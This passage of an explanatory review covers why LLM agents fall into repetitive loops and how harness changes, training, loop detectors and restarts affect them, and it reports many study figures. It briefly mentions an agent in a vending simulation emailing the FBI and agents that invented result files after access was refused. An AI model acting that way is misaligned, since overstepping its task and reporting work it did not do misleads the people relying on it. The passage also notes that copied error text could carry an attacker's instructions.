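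The percentages depend on the annotator's judgement of what went wrong and then on Sinha and colleagues' judgement of whether it resembled self-conditioning. They warn that even the correctness of a single step is subjective in these tasks.

The figures are also shares of failures, not of all runs. If an agent failed 20% of its ALFWorld games, 48% of those failures would be about one game in ten. Successful runs might contain repeated mistakes that the agent recovered from, so we can't tell how often a repeated mistake leads to failure without annotating those runs too. The high share for ALFWorld fits the earlier transcripts, in which the game kept returning "Nothing happens."

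### Loops written into the program

An agent can also run forever because its harness has no effective limit. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for this fault in 6,549 public code repositories, each containing a Python agent application built with one of eight common frameworks. Their program traced each path by which a model's output could lead to another model call, then checked whether a limit on turns, time or spending covered the whole path.

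The search found 340 candidates, which a filter using GPT-5.5 reduced to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently and, after discussion, confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, about 0.7% of the repositories. The true share could be higher because the search could miss faults. The researchers examined code and didn't watch the agents run, so the count doesn't show how often these loops ran out of control.

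The most common fault was retrying without a limit. In one project, the harness prompted the model for a plan and prompted it again whenever the answer failed to parse. In another, an assistant published by Nvidia, the harness responded to an empty reply by adding the instruction "Respond with a real output." and calling the model again.

Neither loop needs amplification to continue. The first can send the same request each time, and the second adds copies of the developer's instruction, not of the model's own failed reply. Gumaan likewise distinguishes loops in the program from repetition by the model, but the two can combine. In 19 of the 68 faults, the messages or other stored state grew with each round. In at least one of these, a wrapper for a commercial model, the harness added the model's own tool requests to the history. If the model began to copy such a request, nothing in the program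 would reliably stop it.

*Loop Engineering* (2026) examined a related group of 256 repositories with signs of automatic agent loops. Claude Code, which annotated the files, recorded a spending or turn limit in 101 of them, a way to check results in 76, and a goal or stopping condition in 55. These figures might not include limits set outside the repository, such as in an account with the model's provider. Only 35 repositories saved state from one loop to the next. In the others, an agent's mistakes could still reach a later run through the code or documents it had changed.

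### What agents manage in late 2026

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The models in the vending-machine and Pokémon records date from 2024 and 2025, and their failure rates don't show how often current models fail. In that period, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete with a 50% success rate was already doubling every seven months, according to a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, cited by Sinha and colleagues.

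Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. All three were thinking models, and the gap suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played Pokémon, was well behind the best models of its year at carrying out long sequences of steps.

Success on day-long tasks limits how strong harmful amplification can usually be. Suppose a task takes 1,000 model calls and one unrepaired error spoils it. To succeed half the time, an agent can leave only about one error unrepaired in every 1,400 calls. It must therefore avoid or repair nearly all its mistakes, which would be very difficult if each mistake made the next much more likely. Software is a favourable case, however, because compilers and tests report many errors soon after the agent makes them, while an agent negotiating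 with suppliers may not learn of a mistake for days.

An agent can also perform well on average and still spiral in rare runs. If one run in 200 spiraled badly, a five-run test would miss the problem about 97.5% of the time, while a company running 10,000 agents a day would see about 50 cases a day. Reports of repetition continued into 2026. Gumaan notes that agent frameworks include loop detectors and step limits because agents still get stuck repeating failed calls, and cites work by Zenkri and Brock (2026) on an agent solving a mechanical puzzle. That agent succeeded up to 2.85 times as often when its observations were made less accurate, apparently because it fell into fewer repetitive loops.

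Newer business simulations are longer and more varied. *AutoVend* (2026) lists Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, as well as a version in which several agents compete and others in which agents run a supermarket or up to four online shops. These tests mainly score the money an agent makes, which can miss erratic behavior. In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the highest average profit but also wrote the email to the FBI.

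## Tests of remedies

Developers can change which text an agent's harness keeps, which messages it adds, which outputs it allows or how many attempts it makes. Testing these changes also provides evidence about what causes a problem. Deleting earlier text should help if an agent repeats a command because it is copying that text. It won't help if the agent would choose the command anyway, and it may remove the only sign that the command has already failed.

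### Trimming and summarising the history

A simple way to reduce self-conditioning is to show the model fewer of its old errors. Sinha and colleagues tried this on their running-total task by giving Gemma 3 12B a sliding window of only its most recent turns. The model stayed accurate for longer as the window got smaller. A smaller window also shortens the context, so the test doesn't separate the effect of fewer errors from that of length. The task also suits a window unusually well, because the model needs only the last total and the new word. Wan and colleagues' agents likewise did better with only their last six rounds in the context.

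Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, found the opposite on CodeGym, a set of tasks that each take many tool calls. They counted a loop whenever an agent repeated an earlier call with the same arguments and got the same result. In one case, an agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B:

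| What changed | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full history) | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Older text cut off | 65.3% | 18.0% | 16.1 |
| Older text summarised | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Summaries, with exact duplicate calls blocked | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Summaries, with a reflection when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Summaries, with a model trained on its own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

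An agent may repeat an action if its context has no record of having done it. To test this, Chen and colleagues made two versions of each of 300 histories, removing the record of the latest completed call from one. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing. Here, having the call in the context made the model less likely to repeat it, which is the reverse of amplification.

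A record of past calls doesn't always prevent loops, though. In a quarter of the summarised runs, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Agents still looped in 52–63% of runs when their summaries listed every past call or every action tried.

Summarising also saved almost no tokens in this test, because the agent took more steps with summaries. It used about 23,900 tokens per task with them and 24,300 without. The harness summarised after only 4,096 tokens, much earlier than most working agents would, so the damage may be smaller in practice. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, looped 2.9 times as often in runs with summaries as in runs with the full history. But the runs with summaries were all long enough to need one, and longer runs offer more chances to loop.

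### Describing a failure without quoting it

Gumaan tried a narrower edit, in which the harness replaced a failed call with a short description built from its own error data. For example, the description might say that an attempt to create an event failed because an argument was badly formatted. The model still received the diagnosis but no longer had the call's text to copy. In the controlled tool-calling test, where fixed rules had produced the failed calls, this removed 76% of the rise in the call's log-probability. A bare marker that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from the description's wording.

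After the edit, the agent can no longer see what it wrote, so a general description may not be enough to correct a mistake in one particular value.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own calls in 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. Only the harness differed:

| Harness | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
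|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Failed call replaced by a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Text of failed call blocked | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Description and block together | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Failed call deleted | 80% | 67% | 33% |

The description halved the repeats, but with 24 tasks this difference could be due to chance. Blocking reduced them by more than chance would likely explain, yet the agent solved no more tasks. Repetition was only one of its problems, since 18% of its actions were ordinary sentences where the harness required a tool call.

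Deleting the failed call multiplied exact repeats by 2.6. An agent that makes one valid call and then the same failing call five times would score exactly 80%, so most runs with a failure probably looked similar.

### Instructions and re-checking

The instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on repetition. In the controlled test, it raised the failed call's log-probability by 0.07 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. The fall in repetition from 31% to 24% in the free runs could also be chance. But the instruction was the only change that clearly raised the number of tasks solved, and the agent wrote fewer tokens per run (47 against 67). Gumaan doesn't offer a firm explanation, though the instruction may have made the model more careful in general.

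Sinha and colleagues asked models to check their previous total at every turn, and to add up all the earlier values again if necessary. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step became more accurate in the early turns. But the checks used so many tokens that the context window filled sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply than it did without the checks. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making new arithmetic errors. These models had shown no self-conditioning, so there was less for re-checking to fix.

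### How an error message reaches the model

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) varied how error messages were delivered to 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their tests distinguish temporary faults, such as a busy server, after which the agent should repeat the same call, from fixable errors, after which it should change an argument. If permission is denied, the agent should stop and tell the user. A remedy that prevents all exact repetition would therefore do harm, because it would also block correct retries after temporary faults.

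In the first study, six models each had 720 conversations, one for each combination of 60 invented scenarios, three kinds of error and four ways of delivering the error. When the error stayed in the tool's reply, as it normally does, five of the six models repeated the call after a temporary fault at most 37% of the time. When the harness instead removed the failed call and restated it in a note in the user's message, with one sentence of advice, all six models repeated the call every time.

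With that form, Llama-3.1-8B never stopped after being denied permission, even when the note included "Do not call any tool again." When the harness kept the failed call and added a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

The second study therefore compared removing the failed call with keeping it and putting the same note in a new user message. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the ordinary transcript, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with it kept. Models outside the Llama family did about equally well on average with either method.

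Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in real programming sessions. Qwen3.6-27B chose a correct action in 57.8% of cases when the failed call was kept and 45.6% when it was removed. The difference for a second model was smaller and could be due to chance. The 30 points came from only six sessions, and the difference for Qwen3.6-27B was no longer clear under stricter scoring.

The notes in these two studies always gave the right advice, so the scores measure how well a model follows advice, not how well it diagnoses a fault. In a third study, software had to classify each error before writing the note. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, the notes raised the pass rate after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two larger ones. The software gave the right advice for only about 30%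 of these errors. On the Loud/Quiet benchmark, the notes had no measurable effect.

A small test with a programming agent shows why stopping matters. When a data service refused access, all 12 runs with the notes reported the problem and wrote no result file. Without the notes, five of 12 runs wrote a file, whose contents the agent must have invented.

The extra computation is small. In the real sessions, the median number of tokens to process at the next step was 1,081, compared with about 954 for the ordinary transcript. The larger risks are to safety. Advice to retry could lead an agent to make a payment twice if the first attempt had gone through. Copying a tool's error text into a user message also gives that text more authority, which an attacker could exploit.

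### Deliberately false observations

Less accurate feedback can reduce loops. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) used a mechanical lock with four two-position parts, some of which block others. The agent had 20 steps to find out which parts to move and in what order. In a simulation with GPT-4o, software sometimes reported the opposite of what an action had done. The agent opened the lock in 23.3% of trials when all reports were accurate and in roughly two thirds when 40% were false. Its success rate fell again when the share of false reports rose above 40%.

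Zenkri and Brock counted a loop when a sequence of at least three actions appeared twice in a trial. Loops were about 26% less common when 40% of reports were false than when none were, and the agent generally succeeded more often where loops were rarer. This is a correlation from 30 trials per setting, so the false reports may have helped in other ways, such as by leading the agent to retry moves it had ruled out.

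The result fits the idea that unchanging feedback keeps an agent stuck, as "Nothing happens" may have done to the ReAct agents. But false reports are a poor remedy outside a puzzle, because an agent that edits files or handles orders could hardly work with 40% of its results reversed. If variety is what helps, an occasional random action might work as well without filling the context with false statements.

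### Blocking repeats and training against them

Gumaan's block acts while the model is writing. If the text so far matches all but the last token of a failed call, the software sets that token's probability to zero. Blocking the first token would be simpler, but it would also rule out the corrected call, which usually begins the same way.

In one example, an agent tried to save a converted distance to a file, using an expression that the tool didn't accept. With the standard transcript, it wrote the same failing call five times. With the block, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, which brought it no closer to solving the task. A block like this would also stop an agent from retrying the same call after a temporary fault, when retrying is the correct response.

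Chen and colleagues' version of the block let the model propose a duplicate call but returned the earlier result instead of running the tool again. This lowered the loop rate from 57.3% to 46.7%, but the model still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block (69.8%).

One remedy was to train Qwen3-8B on its own loops. Each training pair matched a repeated call with the first later action in the same run that was different and didn't repeat anything. Training on 8,000 of these pairs taught the model to prefer the later action and reduced its loop rate to 6.1%, without using correct answers or a judge.

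Some of this drop may reflect shorter runs. The trained agent averaged 4.7 steps per task instead of 15, so it had fewer chances to repeat itself, and it solved almost the same share of tasks as before. The evidence is better for Qwen3-32B, whose loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9% while its success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Unlike changing a harness, training also requires access to the model's weights.

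### Votes, step limits and loop detectors

Sinha and colleagues sampled several independent answers per turn from Gemma 3 12B and kept the most common one, using about as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would have taken. This improved accuracy only slightly, much less than reasoning did. One reason may be that every sample was generated from the same flawed history, so voting could remove random slips but not errors that the history made likely in every sample.

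A step limit restricts how long a loop can run but doesn't make loops less likely. It can also cut off slow runs that would have succeeded. In Zenkri and Brock's tests with a real robot, OpenAI's o1 received exact readings of the lock's position and had opened the lock in eight of ten trials by step 15. A limit of 14 steps would have turned at least one of those successes into a failure.

Loop detectors are meant to stop only the runs that are stuck. According to Chen and colleagues, the programming agent OpenHands is considered stuck when the same action returns the same observation four times in a row. A rule like this takes little compute, but it misses longer cycles such as those in the lock puzzle, and it can flag an agent that is only waiting. Chen and colleagues also had a stuck agent write a reflection after detection, as in Reflexion, but the loop rate barely changed (55.3% against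 57.3%).

### Restarting from scratch or from saved files

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured when restarting an agent helps. They ran a programming agent based on Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with random sampling and a limit of 100 steps. The agent solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none, so restarting could make a difference only on the other 45.

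They then studied 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent sometimes solved. They rebuilt the files and the context at many points in each run and let the agent continue from each one, usually at least eight times. The share of continuations that succeeded is an estimate of the agent's chance of success from that point.

In 30 of these runs, there was a point, on average around step 7, where a fresh start with the remaining steps looked at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. The researchers restarted the agent eight times for each of the 30 runs, and 39% of the restarts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% chance of success from continuing. The 26% is probably a little low, because they used the same estimates to choose where to restart.

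Whether restarting a run helped or hurt depended on when it was restarted. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting every run at step 10 would lower overall success by seven points, because it would interrupt runs that were going well. Restarting at what a language model judged to be the first mistake would lower it by three to eight points. Their own method needed an average of 331 continuations per failed run, far too many for everyday use.

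A compromise is to clear the conversation but keep the files, which preserves finished work along with any mistakes in it. In 35 of the 47 failed runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit, when it had changed little or nothing in the files. The problem at that stage was mostly in the context, often a wrong diagnosis, and clearing the conversation should remove it. Once the agent has written the diagnosis into the code, the saved files may lead a fresh context to the same conclusion. The safest information to carry over is what something other than the model has checked, such as the true count that brought all of Serval's ledger runs back on track.

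### Whether to clear the context after a failure

Yang recommends clearing the context before a retry, but Gumaan found that deleting the failed call led to the most repetition. Some developers deliberately keep failures in the context. Woo and colleagues cite one of them, Yichao Ji, who argues from experience with the agent Manus that a model stops repeating an action when evidence of the failure stays in its context. An unedited transcript also lets the provider reuse earlier computation.

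Yang and Gumaan disagree partly because they studied different remedies and outcomes. Yang modeled clearing a whole failed attempt and predicted whether the agent would eventually succeed, assuming that leftover failures do harm. Gumaan deleted only the failed calls and counted exact repeats. Gumaan's agent solved eight tasks with deletion and ten with the standard transcript, but that difference is too small to show which method helps the agent solve more tasks.

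With greedy decoding, the same context always produces the same call, so deleting the failed call guaranteed that the agent would write it again. Random sampling can produce a different call, and Kapoor and colleagues' simple programming agent relied on sampling when it started afresh. But sampling may not be enough when one action is much more likely than the rest, as Chen and colleagues' 48.8% repeat rate shows. At that rate, if each try were independent, an agent would need about two tries on average to do something different.

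Gumaan's two tests also seem to conflict. In the controlled test, deleting the failed call removes the whole copying effect by definition, because it restores the context from before the attempt. Greedy decoding would never have produced the failed calls from that earlier context. In the free runs, the failed call was the model's first choice, so restoring the earlier context also restored the preference for that call.

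Model size may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Woo and colleagues calculated corrective gain for most of their models, all with at least 3 billion parameters. The gain averaged about +0.5 nats per token, so recording a failure made the failed call less likely on average. All six of Gumaan's smaller models showed the reverse. Even in the larger models, recording a failure made the failed call more likely in about 12% of cases.

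The two studies also differ in the kind of failed call, not just in model size. Some of Woo and colleagues' failed calls were sensible requests that met a temporary fault. In Gumaan's free runs, where the model chose its own calls, even a small model repeated its failures less often when the record stayed in the context than when the harness deleted it. Testing both kinds of failed call on small and large models would separate the effect of model size from that of the kind of call.

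Whether the harness keeps or deletes a failed call may matter less if it adds something useful after the failure. When Woo and colleagues put the same note in a new user message, removing the failed call lowered the share of correct actions by only 3.8 percentage points in the smaller models and 1.9 in the larger ones.
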